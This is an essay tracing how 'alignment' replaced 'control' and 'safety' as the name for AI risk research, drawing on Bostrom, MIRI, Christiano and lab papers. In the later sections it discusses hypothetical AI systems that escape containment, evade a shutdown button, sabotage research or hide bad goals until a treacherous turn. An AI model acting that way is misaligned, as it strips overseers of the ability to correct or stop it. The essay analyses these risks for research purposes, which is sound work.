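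Some results are still hard to judge. If an agent writes a fantasy novel, the user would have to read all of it to give feedback. Leike and colleagues suggested training simpler agents to help the user judge the novel by summarising the plot, checking the spelling or following the characters' development. Repeating the procedure could then produce more capable helpers for harder tasks. The researchers did not know whether the helpers' small mistakes would accumulate.

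Researchers at DeepMind hoped that a good enough reward model would solve a whole class of problems, including agents that resist being switched off or cheat when nobody is watching. They also included "containment breach", in which an agent has an incentive to get around its confinement. Bostrom had treated confinement as one possible answer to the control problem, while DeepMind treated an agent's incentive to escape as one symptom of a failure to align it.

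Leike and colleagues also applied the new name to older work. They traced the alignment problem back to Isaac Asimov's 1942 story about the laws of robotics, and listed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* among later works that echoed it. They described the oversight problem from the 2016 paper on accidents as a narrower version of alignment.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" argued that its approach suited machine learning. The approach could benefit from progress in existing techniques, and researchers could begin experiments immediately by hiding a game's score from an agent and using it to generate artificial feedback. These are good reasons to work on reward models, but they don't explain why the paper used the word "alignment" rather than "control".

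### The human side of alignment

On 19 February 2019, OpenAI's Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, which defined "AI alignment (or value alignment)" as the task of ensuring that AI systems reliably do what humans want. They divided the task into defining human values, gathering data about them, and finding algorithms that can learn from the data. They treated the two names as equivalent, which restored the word "value" that MIRI had worked to remove.

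Irving and Askell said that the problem already existed, citing biases in training data and news feeds that learn from clicks and likes instead of from what people would choose on reflection. They expected it to become harder as AI systems took on more important work and began to give plausible but wrong answers.

The experiments Irving and Askell proposed, however, did not involve machine learning. The systems of the time could not hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so people would play the AI debaters while others acted as judges. Irving and Askell wanted to know whether debate improves a judge's reasoning or exaggerates its faults. They suspected that debate might help judges above a certain threshold of ability and mislead those below it. In a post announcing the paper, *AI safety needs social scientists*, they said that OpenAI was hiring full-time social scientists to do this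 work. As they understood it, alignment research could therefore address systems more capable than those that existed.

"Safety" remained the name for the larger activity. When OpenAI set up a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, it said that its staff of about 100 worked in three main areas, one of which it called "safety". "Alignment" was the more technical word and appeared mainly in research.

### How far machine learning explains the choice

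The authors of these documents gave reasons for many things, but not for the word "alignment":

| Document | Date | Main term | What the authors gave a reason for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | June 2016 | Accidents, safety | Discussing practical problems instead of superintelligence |
| Taylor and colleagues | July 2016 | Alignment | Preparing for more capable learning systems |
| Christiano on prosaic AI | November 2016 | Control, later changed to alignment | Starting work before powerful AI exists |
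| Christiano and colleagues | June 2017 | Human preferences | Learning a reward that is hard to write down |
| OpenAI's Charter | April 2018 | Safety | Helping a rival to avoid a race |
| Irving and colleagues | May 2018 | Safety in the title, alignment in the text | Dealing with the problem during training |
| Leike and colleagues | November 2018 | Agent alignment | Building on existing machine-learning methods |
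| *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* | February 2019 | Safety in the title, alignment in the text | Studying the people who provide the data |

The claim that the labs chose "alignment" because it suited machine learning is mostly an inference made afterwards from how well the word fits. The inference is reasonable, since Leike and colleagues could apply the word to a translation score without explaining it. But MIRI adopted "alignment" before it had a machine-learning agenda, Amodei and colleagues reached machine-learning researchers by writing about accidents, and Christiano used the name "control" when he argued for studying existing techniques.

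The word may also have spread through a small group of collaborators. Christiano and Dario Amodei were both co-authors of the papers on accidents, human preferences and debate. Jan Leike of DeepMind worked with them on the human preferences paper in 2017, and he and his co-authors thanked both, along with Bostrom, for help with their 2018 paper. These lab papers made little use of "alignment" before Christiano changed his own terminology in 2017, but within a year or so of the change it was their normal term. This timing suggests that colleagues passed the word on. Its fit with machine learning probably made it easy to keep, but doesn't explain why anyone adopted it.

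### Later usage

By 2021 alignment was an established part of machine-learning research. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divided ML safety into four problems: robustness, monitoring, alignment and "external safety". It described alignment as "steering ML systems". Two of its four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also co-written the 2016 paper on accidents. That earlier paper had grouped some of the failures covered by robustness with badly chosen objectives, while the 2021 paper listed robustness and alignment separately.

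The labs also used the word for teams, such as the one Christiano ran at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI research, listed teams at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic among those working on "AI alignment". It defined alignment as creating systems that "robustly try to do what their designers intended", even when the systems become much more capable than their designers. This definition combines Christiano's emphasis on trying with DeepMind's emphasis on intentions.

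*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025), written at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the labs' systems, outlines what a developer would have to show before relying on a very capable AI. An "alignment safety case" is an argument that a system will not take actions on its own that could lead to egregious harm, even though it is able to. The paper's example is an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the company's work by producing false results. Developers would use debate to train the system to be honest and would continue the training while it was in use. They would also have to show that its surroundings could tolerate some errors. The method comes from the 2018 OpenAI paper, but Bostrom described the danger in 2014, that a project cannot trust the AI it has built.

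## How far "alignment" had replaced "control" by 2019

By the end of 2019, researchers worried about advanced AI had a prize, a newsletter and an online forum with "alignment" in their names. None of these replaced anything with "control" in its name. In the names and titles that can be dated, the terms that "alignment" replaced were mostly "AI safety", "AI risk" and the name of one of MIRI's research programmes. "The control problem" remained in use elsewhere, for example as the title of a Wikipedia article.

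### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar, in California, and asked the participants to agree on principles for AI. The result was the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles that includes "alignment", "control" and "safety":

| Principle | Wording | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | "Safety" | AI systems that are safe and secure for as long as they operate |
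| 10 | "Value Alignment" | Highly autonomous systems whose goals and behaviour align with human values |
| 16 | "Human Control" | People choosing whether and how to delegate decisions to AI systems |
| 22 | "strict safety and control measures" | Precautions with systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves |

The "Human Control" principle concerns delegation rather than Bostrom's control problem, so a hospital that lets its doctors decide whether a program should read scans is already following it. Principle 22 is closer to Bostrom's capability control, and principle 10 to his motivation selection. The list therefore splits his problem between "control" and "alignment", much as Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had split it among several headings in 2015.

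Many people helped word the Asilomar principles. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers drew up a list from existing reports, revised it after surveying people who planned to attend, and had small groups rework it at the conference. They then surveyed all the attendees on each version of each principle and kept only those with at least 90 percent support. A large majority of the attendees, who came from universities and industry, were evidently comfortable with "value alignment", although they were judging whole principles and not the term itself.

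Two of the signatories explained how they understood the phrase. Anca Dragan of Berkeley, who had co-written the paper that defined value alignment as a game, said that robots will try to optimise whatever people tell them to rather than revolt, so people have to ask for the world they actually want. Francesca Rossi of IBM wanted the principle to cover systems that work closely with a person who makes the final decision, as well as autonomous ones, and she wanted that person to be sure the system's values match their own. Her version has little to do with superintelligence, so by early 2017 the phrase had reached people whose concerns were quite different from Bostrom's.

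### A prize, a newsletter and a forum

In *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) offered $5,000 for new ideas about AI alignment and accepted entries from 3 November to the end of that year. Christiano funded the prize and had the final say on the winners.

The prize's organisers defined AI alignment as work on ensuring that future intelligence greater than our own will have goals aligned with humanity's. They welcomed research on related social, economic and political questions, but not on the dangers of existing machine-learning systems, unless it bore on smarter-than-human intelligence. Christiano drew a similar line in his undated call for research proposals, which offered money for work on existential risk (the risk of a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover) but not for work on short-term problems. The organisers still tied "alignment" to superintelligence,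 as Bostrom had tied "the control problem", but a year after the prize began, researchers at DeepMind were using the word for the faults of a translation score.

Some entrants still used older terms. One essay was titled "Friendly AI through Ontology Autogeneration", another was about achieving "Friendly AI" by sustaining human agency, and a third was about "the true AI box". The announcement had used "alignment" throughout, so these entrants had certainly seen the word. They evidently treated "Friendly AI" as another name for the same subject.

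The contest ran for four rounds, according to LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, a page on the discussion site that hosted it:

| Round | Entries | Winners | Paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
| Second | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| Third | 12 | 2 | $10,000 |
| Fourth | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |

The page gives the total as $50,000, but the four rounds add up to $60,000. The organisers blamed the fall in entries on the prize's lack of prestige, so it is not a sign that interest in the word was fading. They also found that running the prize took a lot of their time.

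Rohin Shah, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), started the *Alignment Newsletter* on 9 April 2018, two days after Christiano published his definition of alignment. Russell had founded CHAI at Berkeley in 2016. *Alignment Newsletter* (Shah, 2018) described the newsletter as a weekly publication with recent content relevant to AI alignment. The first issue went to Shah and one test recipient. A year later the newsletter had 889 subscribers and two more writers, according to *Alignment newsletter one year retrospective* (Shah, 2019).

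Of the three, only the forum replaced something older. Its predecessor was MIRI's Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, named after "agent foundations", MIRI's term for its abstract mathematical research. The new site opened in beta as the Alignment Forum on 10 July 2018 and launched officially as the AI Alignment Forum on 29 October. These dates come from an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement.

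The developers chose "alignment" because it was broader than the old name. *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* explains that they wanted a site with a wider scope, since *agent foundations* is only one approach to alignment. The same notice describes the old forum as a place for technical discussion of "AI safety", so the developers were using both terms for the field. They also had practical reasons for the change, because the old site was hard to maintain and hard for newcomers to join. MIRI helped to move all the old posts across and redirect the old web addresses, according to its *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018). Years of earlier discussion therefore now appear under the new name, which makes "alignment" look older on the site than it is.

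One later commenter thought that "AI alignment" really took off with Shah's newsletter and the forum. The timing is about right, but the newsletter's first issue reached only two people, and by then Christiano had already renamed his blog and paid for a prize. Shah probably picked a word that his readers were already using. The three projects were also connected. Christiano paid for the prize, MIRI helped build the forum, and two MIRI researchers wrote one of the three series of posts that opened it. Together the projects show that a well-connected group had settled on a name, but not that AI researchers in general had.

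### One review, four titles

A better test is a series in which the author and the task stay the same and only the name for the field changes. Every year from 2016, a writer under the pseudonym Larks reviewed the research of organisations concerned with the dangers of AI, compared it with their budgets, and advised donors where to give, a job Larks likened to a securities analyst's.

The first of these posts was the *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, and the next was the *2017 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity Comparison*. Larks changed "Safety" to "Alignment" in the *2018 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, posted on 18 December 2018, and kept "Alignment" in the *2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*.

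| Year | Noun in the title | Noun in the opening lines |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI Risk | AI risk |
| 2017 | AI Safety | AI safety |
| 2018 | AI Alignment | AI safety |
| 2019 | AI Alignment | AI safety |

The titles in the series show "alignment" replacing "safety", which had replaced "risk" only a year earlier. They cannot show "alignment" replacing "control", because none of them uses that word.

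The change was also shallower than the titles suggest. In 2018 and 2019 Larks still began by promising to review the work of organisations "working on AI safety", almost word for word as in 2017. In the 2018 review, Larks also compared two kinds of "safety research", one aimed at present systems and the other at superintelligence, and described the review's focus as "AI risk work". Larks had also used "alignment" before it appeared in a title. In the 2016 review, while discussing research on systems that people can interrupt, Larks remarked that in the long run we will have to solve "the AI alignment problem". Larks used "safety", "risk" and "alignment" almost interchangeably, and "alignment" was coming into fashion when it entered the title in 2018.

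Larks posted the 2018 and 2019 reviews on the AI Alignment Forum, among other places, and may have chosen their titles to match the venue. If so, the titles would still reflect the forum's influence, but they would be weaker evidence of Larks's own preference. The forum now also hosts the 2017 review, which has kept "AI Safety" in its title.

Later summaries can apply the word "alignment" to work that did not yet use it. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* has a 2016 entry for the start of an annual "AI alignment literature review". The series did start that year, but with "AI Risk" in its title, so anyone counting uses of "alignment" from the timeline would date this one two years too early.

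### Where "control" survived

In 2020 the Wikipedia article on the subject was still titled "AI control problem". It had a section on "motivation control", a term close to Bostrom's "motivation selection". According to the commenter who credited the newsletter and the forum, editors renamed that section "alignment" in April 2020. On *Talk:AI alignment*, the article's discussion page, an outline for a major update includes a note that motivation control focuses on alignment and could be renamed. This makes the renaming plausible, but the commenter is the only source for the month.

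If the commenter is right, "alignment" entered the article's headings as the name of one part of the control problem, which is roughly where it would fall in Bostrom's scheme. The whole article is now called "AI alignment".

In November 2017, someone commenting on the AI Alignment Prize said they had seen it advertised on the Reddit forum r/ControlProblem. People who read about the subject under the old name were therefore also hearing about it under the new one. The forum's name is weak evidence of what its members preferred, because Reddit does not let forums change their names.

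*Control and Responsible Innovation* is an undated draft report from the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, on a project funded by the Future of Life Institute. Its contents list includes a section on "AI Safety and Ethics" and one by the philosopher Shannon Vallor on "Value Alignment and Machine Ethics", so the title and contents list use all three competing words. Russell's contribution, "Towards Provably Beneficial AI", has none of them in its heading.

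The most prominent surviving use of "control" is in the subtitle of Russell's own book, which includes the phrase "the Problem of Control" and was the newest popular book by a leading researcher in 2019. Almost exactly a year later, on 6 October 2020, W. W. Norton published *The Alignment Problem: Machine Learning and Human Values*, a book for general readers that the American writer Brian Christian based on interviews with researchers. By late 2020, then, "the alignment problem" could go on the cover of a popular book.

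### "AI safety" as the third name

"AI safety" had more users than "alignment" or "control" in some of the places where one would expect "alignment" to be strongest. When Shah's newsletter turned one, his research centre, CHAI, announced the anniversary in *Rohin Shah Publishes One Year Retrospective on the Alignment Newsletter* (2019), which describes the newsletter as summarising recent papers "related to AI safety". CHAI apparently expected "safety" to need less explanation than "alignment". In 2018, the year the newsletter and the forum began, Stanford opened a Center for AI Safety. Timelines Wiki lists all three as events in the history of AI safety.

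David Krueger, who had co-written DeepMind's 2018 paper on agent alignment, wrote in his 2021 doctoral thesis that "AI safety" had until recently been the most common term for technical work on reducing existential risk from AI, but that "AI alignment" was now more popular. He quotes the passage in a later blog post, *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*.

The passage contains no figures, and "until recently" could mean 2018 or 2020. It is one researcher's impression, though an informed one written close to the time, and it covers only work on existential risk. If "safety" was still the more common term in that work until shortly before 2021, "alignment" can hardly have become the standard term across AI research by 2019. By then, it had only become the usual name for new projects among people close to MIRI and Christiano, and a normal term in papers from OpenAI and DeepMind.

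Krueger also has an explanation for why both "AI safety" and "alignment" lasted. In his view, people concerned about existential risk adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to make their concern more respectable, by including problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. He cites "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as an example. The broader term was less useful to people who wanted to discuss only a superintelligent system pursuing the wrong goals, and they could use "alignment" for that. On this account, the two terms had different uses, so one did not have to replace the other.

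Some people still argued for "safety" as the main name. *Branding*, an undated forum post, prefers "AGI safety", where AGI means AI with general abilities like a person's. It argues that engineers, politicians and military leaders already know what safety engineering is, whereas people who hear "AI alignment" for the first time have no idea what it means. One reader objected that, according to a friend who had visited Washington, military leaders dislike the word "safety". Someone replied that DARPA, the US military's research agency, had programmes with names such as Safe Genes and Safe Documents. Another reader suggested saying "control" to anyone who takes "safety" to mean a ban.

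The connotations of each word have kept changing. Krueger recalls a researcher who told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

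## The argument for designing goals over containing a system

One argument for the word "alignment" is that it names the better method, since it is wiser to build a system with good goals than to restrain one that may have bad ones. Yudkowsky and Christiano both wrote versions of this argument. It is fairly strong as advice about method, but much weaker as a reason to rename the field.

### The bridge comparison

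In his Arbital article on AI alignment, last edited in January 2017, Yudkowsky compared building an advanced AI to building a bridge. Engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety", because standing up is part of what a bridge has to do. He thought that building an advanced AI and getting good outcomes from it should likewise be treated as a single problem.

Yudkowsky used the comparison to criticize the term "AI safety", which he thought understated how much alignment should be part of building the machine. He objected to "control problem" for a different reason, its tone.

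Russell had already made a similar point about AI research in an answer on Edge. He wrote that researchers had followed economics and statistics in treating a machine's utility function as given from outside. When a machine did something stupid, they could say its decisions were excellent and only the function was wrong. Russell objected that nobody would accept this excuse from a person, because we expect people to learn what is desirable as well as how the world works.

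Both writers give good reasons for making safety part of the design, but those reasons don't settle whether the design should rely on goals or on containment. Russell compared AI to nuclear fusion in 2014, and containment is what fusion physicists build in from the start. Bridge engineers also post weight limits and send out inspectors. The case against relying on containment depends on the idea that an AI with the wrong goals, unlike a bridge, might look for ways around its restraints.

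### Why a box makes a poor main defence

Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* contains the fullest version of this case. It proposes a rule that the people operating an advanced AI should never, by design, come into conflict with it. The reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An advanced AI whose goals conflict with its operators' wishes will search for ways around their safeguards.
2. The operators can't be confident that the search will fail, because it may cover strategies they never imagined. The more capable the AI, the less confident they can be.
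3. They can instead design an AI that never runs such a search.
4. They should therefore rely mainly on the design, and keep safeguards as a fallback.

In the first premise, an AI is a program that searches for strategies. If reaching the internet would serve its goal and its makers have disconnected it, their plan depends on the search finding no other way to connect. They might guard against stray radio signals and gullible staff, but the second premise is about dangers that nobody has thought of. Bostrom similarly argued that the need for a metal mesh around a boxed AI is so easy to overlook that people should wonder what else they have missed.

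The rule still allows designers to put an AI in a box. Nuclear power stations have a concrete shell in case the core melts down, but engineers don't treat the shell as a reason to let the core melt down. Similarly, Arbital recommends keeping an AI under development off the internet. If the AI then tried to escape, its makers should be astonished and should find out which of their assumptions was wrong. Yudkowsky set the same priorities in *Niceness is the first line of defense* in January 2017. He wanted designers to start by imagining that boxes and similar measures did not exist, so that they would focus on making an AI that has no wish to hurt anyone, however much power it has.

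The third premise was the hardest to support at the time. Arbital calls the question of how to follow the rule "a major open problem" and explains why with a shutdown button like the one on Yudkowsky's cauldron-filling robot. If designers make an AI want people to press the button whenever those people wish to, the AI has a reason to influence their wishes. If designers make it want to shut down once somebody has pressed the button, it may first build a second program to finish its task. Designers could try to keep the AI from thinking about the button, but the button is part of the world, so an AI that is good at explaining what it observes may rediscover it.

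Containment has practical advantages over goal design. Bostrom pointed out that physical confinement is easy to set up and works with many kinds of AI, including some whose designers gave no thought to safety. Confinement might fail, but it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe that would not have happened anyway, whereas a mistake in an AI's goals could.

How much containment can do also depends on what the system is built to do. Bostrom thought people could fully box an "oracle", which only answers questions, and partly box a "genie", which carries out one command at a time, but could not box a "sovereign", which acts freely in the world. He did not conclude that an oracle was the safest choice, because it might give a great deal of power to an operator who could misuse it. Although he preferred goal design to containment in the long run, he did not think this preference settled which system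 to build.

### Avoiding a difference and coping with it

Christiano's 2018 postscript drew the contrast more simply: control copes with a difference between an AI's preferences and its operator's, and alignment avoids it.

His automated party planner can illustrate both. If the planner's goal is for its user to have a good party, it has no reason to lie about the caterer, and its makers have avoided the problem. If its only goal is to get its reward, they might cope by having someone check every booking. The second planner may behave just as well as the first as long as the checks work.

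A simple calculation shows when each approach helps. The numbers here are invented. Let *p* be the chance that an AI's goals diverge from its operator's badly enough to cause a disaster if nothing stops it. Let *q* be the chance that the safeguards fail, given that the goals have diverged. The risk of disaster is then

risk = *p* × *q*

With *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.5, the risk is 0.10. Halving *p* through better goal design reduces the risk to 0.05, and so does halving *q* through better safeguards. The formula itself therefore does not favour either approach.

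Now suppose that safeguards get worse as systems become more capable:

| Chance that safeguards fail (*q*) | Risk if *p* = 0.2 | Risk if *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.198 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

As *q* approaches 1, the risk approaches *p*. Halving *q* would still halve the risk, but by assumption nobody knows how to do that any more. If *p* is 0.2 and an extra lock reduces *q* only from 0.99 to 0.98, the risk falls from 0.198 to 0.196. Then only work on *p* can reduce the risk much.

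The argument therefore depends mainly on its second premise, that safeguards become less reliable as AI becomes more capable. This premise is plausible. In a 2015 interview with Quanta Magazine, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, Russell discussed DeepMind's program for playing Atari games. The program could not cheat by tampering with the device that displayed its score, because it could act only inside the game. A machine that acts in the physical world might be able to reach the device, and Russell said it would be harder to prove that such a machine could never interfere with it. The Atari program's limited reach was an effective safeguard that a more capable machine would not have.

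The table also keeps *p* constant as *q* rises, but Russell did not know whether *p* would stay constant. He told Quanta Magazine that increasingly intelligent systems might need ever better value functions to "clean up all the loose ends", or might go on behaving well without them. On Edge, he wrote that nobody yet understood how much more harm small errors in a machine's values would do as its decision-making improved. Slightly undervaluing tidiness makes a household robot a nuisance, but an equally small error in a much more powerful system might cause a disaster, which would count as a rise in *p*.

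There is also reason to think that *p* could fall. In the same answer, Russell wrote that learning human values does not seem intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works, so a more capable machine might be better at both. But a machine can learn what people's values are without having a reason to act on them, so better understanding would reduce *p* only if the machine already had such a reason.

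If *p* rose from 0.2 to 0.4 while *q* approached 1, the risk would approach 0.4. Goal design would still be the only method that could reduce the risk much, but perhaps nobody should build the system yet. The argument supports choosing goal design over containment, but it doesn't establish that goal design is good enough.

*p* and *q* may also affect each other. Suppose makers halve *p* by correcting every bad tendency they can see. The AI systems that still have bad goals might then mostly be ones that hide them well, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, and safeguards might fail against these more often. If *q* rose from 0.5 to 0.8 as *p* fell from 0.2 to 0.1, the risk would be 0.08 rather than 0.05. Goal design can also make safeguards more reliable, because a shutdown button works best on an AI that doesn't want to disable it.

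Safeguards look most useful on systems that are dangerous but not yet able to defeat them. For such a system, *q* might be 0.1, which makes the risk 0.02 when *p* is 0.2, a tenth of what it would be without safeguards. *Superintelligence 13* treats containment as little more than a delay but acknowledges that this may be too pessimistic. A contained AI might be almost as useful as one that shares its makers' goals, or might at least help them reach a more stable situation. If it helped them learn to halve *p* before they built anything more powerful, containment would also reduce the later risk.

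### Whether alignment includes boxing

"The control problem" already covered both designing goals and containing a system, and Bostrom ranked goal design first, so the contrast between the two approaches does not match the two names very well. MIRI was also interested in goals before it adopted the term "alignment". Yudkowsky had subtitled his 2001 work on Friendly AI "The Analysis and Design of Benevolent Goal Architectures".

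Russell also allowed for both methods. In *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*, a notice of his Cambridge lecture, Krakovna (2015) mentioned "containment and value alignment" together as research problems in keeping future AI beneficial.

MIRI used "alignment" broadly. According to the longer of the staff accounts, written years later, MIRI's alignment problem included boxing and limits on what a system can do, as Bostrom's control problem had. MIRI wanted researchers to concentrate on getting good outcomes by whatever technical means worked, and worried that a narrower definition would lead them to neglect something useful.

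In another comment, a MIRI staff member drew the boundary differently. They would not count working out how to disconnect an AI from outside networks as alignment research, because that concerns the AI's surroundings more than the AI. They would count making an AI too socially inept to think of deceiving its operators while leaving it superhuman at nanotechnology. They would even count an AI that wants to kill people, if researchers had kept it too limited to succeed and it therefore had to cooperate. Someone replied that it would be odd to call an AI aligned when it wants to murder everyone and just can't get away with it. The staff member answered that this sounded like a lot of political alliances.

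Arbital's pages are better evidence than these recollections because they are closer to the events, and they support a position between the two. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* distinguishes three ways to keep an AI from doing harm with an internet connection. A *directed* AI uses the connection well because it wants to do good and understands how. A *limited* AI does nothing with the connection because its programmers have not approved the internet as something for it to think about. *Opposing* an AI means cutting it off from the internet and enclosing its processors in metal, in case it wants to get out. The main plan relies on directing and limiting, with opposing only as a fallback.

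Arbital's distinction is between measures that shape what an AI tries to do or thinks about and measures that stop it from succeeding. Some limits on ability belong in the first group, along with good goals. Yudkowsky likewise included approved lists among the design principles in his outline of alignment, and defined "AI alignment theory" broadly enough to cover the whole research field.

| Measure | Bostrom's control problem | Arbital | Christiano's alignment (2018) |
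|---|---|---|---|
| Giving an AI good goals | Included | Main plan | Included |
| Building limits into an AI | Included | Main plan | Not enough by itself |
| Putting an AI in a box | Included | Fallback | Excluded |

The contrast between avoiding and coping fits Christiano's sense of "alignment" much better than MIRI's. By his definition, an AI that would betray its operator but can't is not aligned, however well its limits work. He had also considered containment. By December 2014, according to *Superintelligence 13*, he had outlined a way to get useful work from an unfriendly AI and a way to isolate an AI using cryptography.

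This contrast is also less likely to have been the original reason for the change, because Christiano published it only after he and MIRI had both adopted the word "alignment". The argument is a good reason to keep using the word in Christiano's sense, but it is little evidence of why people first adopted it.

### Should a name favour a method?

The main objection is that a name should not settle which method is best. If doctors called the whole study of epidemics "vaccination", quarantine would seem to belong to another field, even during an outbreak with no vaccine. Similarly, "alignment" may make research on containment seem marginal before anyone has shown that goal design will work. Even Arbital describes the central difficulty as unsolved, so it is too early to stop considering alternatives.

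One participant in the 2018 forum discussion of Christiano's definition worried about using "AI alignment" in Christiano's sense because it felt like agreeing with him about which problems were most urgent. The participant was thinking of problems about human values, but the same worry applies to containment.

Christiano replied that separate problems need separate names so that people can compare them, whichever turns out to matter most. Someone who uses one word for both designing good goals and containing a system will struggle even to ask which deserves more funding.

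The reply is convincing when "alignment" names only one of the methods, as it did in Christiano's postscript, which kept "the control problem" as the name of the larger subject. It is less convincing when "alignment" also names the whole field, as it did in the names of the newsletter and the forum. A researcher who works on containment then has to argue that it counts as alignment or accept that it belongs to another field. "AI safety" could still cover both kinds of work, but containment had no equally familiar name of its own until after 2023, when "AI control" returned as a name for safeguards that do not assume an AI has good goals.

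## The argument that "control" sounds adversarial

Another argument for the new name was that "control" sounds adversarial. People made two complaints that are easy to confuse. One was that "control" implies a hostile machine and so misdescribes the technical problem. The other was that it implies forcing a mind to obey, which might be wrong if the mind had interests of its own. Yudkowsky had published the complaint about hostility by January 2017. The complaint about coercion is probably older, but there is little evidence that it led anyone to change the name.

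Each complaint can apply without the other. A program with no feelings that keeps trying to escape from its box is an adversary, but locking the box does not wrong it. Some people would object to building a conscious machine to enjoy sorting mail all day, even though it would not be an adversary.

### An early search for a name

Both complaints appear in an online discussion of what to call MIRI's research. The blog post that started it is undated, but it probably predates MIRI's switch in late 2014, because the writer considers half a dozen names, including "control", without mentioning "alignment". The writer describes MIRI's work as something "we" are doing, so seems to have worked there.

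The writer saw an advantage in the word "control" because it makes people think of containment, which most of them find more believable than a machine that is safe without constraints. The drawback was that somebody might accuse researchers of repeating "the immoral mistakes of the old slavemasters". The writer thought this accusation was false, because a person can believe that conscious machines would matter morally and still want ways to control them, but explaining that takes time. The post settles on "AGI safety" as the least disliked option. A commenter then objected that "control" implies containing or constraining "an otherwise hostile process".

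At least one person close to MIRI had therefore considered, by about 2014, that "control" could sound coercive. This is weak evidence that the concern motivated the change, though. The writer was predicting how a stranger might react, and did not share the objection. Neither MIRI's staff nor Christiano mentions coercion in later accounts of the switch.

A new name would not have answered the moral objection. In another undated discussion, about the terms "safe" and "Friendly", somebody suggested that "slave AI" would be more accurate. In his 2017 talk at Google, Soares warned that people often confuse artificial intelligence with artificial consciousness. After a version of the talk appeared on a forum as *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*, a reader replied that the question of consciousness could not just be ignored. The reader wrote that if AI systems were conscious and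 had moral value, it would be far from clear that it would be a nightmare for them to gradually replace humans. Shaping what a mind wants may even be more troubling than confining it, because a confined mind keeps its own wishes.

### The badly aimed rocket

In his Arbital article on AI alignment, Yudkowsky wrote that names such as "control problem" can sound adversarial, as if a rocket were already pointing in a bad direction and people had to "wrestle with it". He preferred "alignment" because it conveys the idea of pointing an AI in a direction, as people have to point a rocket once they have built it.

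This argument fits Arbital's non-adversarial principle, the rule that an AI should be designed never to come into conflict with its operators. Under that rule, a struggle with the AI means somebody has already made a mistake, so "the control problem" would name the field after a situation its researchers are trying to avoid. Yudkowsky lists the principle in the same article but does not cite it when he discusses the name, so the connection is an inference.

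Yudkowsky objected to treating a conflict as given when the designers might prevent it. The principle does not assume that machines will be harmless.

If "adversarial" means malicious, the complaint that "control" misdescribes the problem is right. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell (2016) explained that the danger comes from running a process that is better at pursuing objectives than the people who specified them, with results that may be unpredictable and irreversible. The process need not have a malevolent consciousness. However, they blamed the media for the picture of an evil machine and did not mention the word "control".

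A machine can also be an adversary without malice. A chess program searches for moves its opponent cannot answer, though it does not dislike the opponent. Bostrom's paperclip machine would treat its overseers in much the same way. "Control" accurately describes that situation, but not a system whose makers have given it the right goals.

### What Bensinger wanted from a name

Christiano's evidence that people disliked "control" is less specific than Yudkowsky's. When he mentioned their objections in 2018, he referred readers to a comment by Bensinger without repeating its reasons. His account shows that people objected to the term before he renamed his blog in 2017, but not whether they thought it suggested hostility, coercion or something else.

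Later in 2018 Christiano quoted a passage in which Bensinger said he wanted a name that kept attention on designing and engineering the system. He wanted people to be able to work on the technical questions without feeling pressure to debate bad actors, conflicts between groups or moral philosophy. Bensinger was explaining why he disliked "AI safety" and "beneficial AI", and nothing in the passage concerns a hostile machine.

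By this standard, "control" has a different fault, because it prompts people to ask who will be in control and so to think about bad actors. Someone raised this problem in a forum exchange before Bostrom's book came out, objecting that an AI under perfect human control could still be extremely dangerous, because most humans are not very altruistic or rational. Bensinger may have had a similar worry, but the quoted passage does not mention "control".

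In the 2017 email thread, Bensinger wanted "AI alignment" to mean Bostrom's second principal–agent problem, which is about a possible conflict of interest between people and their AI. His proposal removed the adversarial-sounding word "control" but kept Bostrom's concept, including the possibility of conflict.

### "Control" as an engineer's word

Christiano's work shows that people could use "control" without thinking of a hostile machine. He used the term while studying how to build systems that would behave like a well-motivated human. He also thought "scalable AI control" was probably "more broadly acceptable" than alternatives such as "the superintelligence control problem". Both phrases contain "control", so he apparently expected "superintelligence" to put people off.

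The participant who raised the danger of bad operators also complained that "control" sounded too tame, like aircraft flight control, an engineering problem that people could solve by gradual improvement. This participant thought the main difficulty was philosophical and worried that people would underestimate it. The other person in the exchange defended "control" as Bostrom's term and as a convenient way to separate the problems of AI from older questions about what society should aim for. This person added that "friendliness" sounded silly and that people could make an AI "safe" merely by limiting what it can do, but admitted that "control" was ambiguous and promised to mention this to Bostrom.

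In engineering, control usually means keeping a system on course. If a rocket drifts two degrees to the left, its control system measures the error and swivels the engine to correct it. Yudkowsky's rocket is therefore an awkward example for his complaint, since rocket engineers use the word "control" without suggesting that they are wrestling an enemy.

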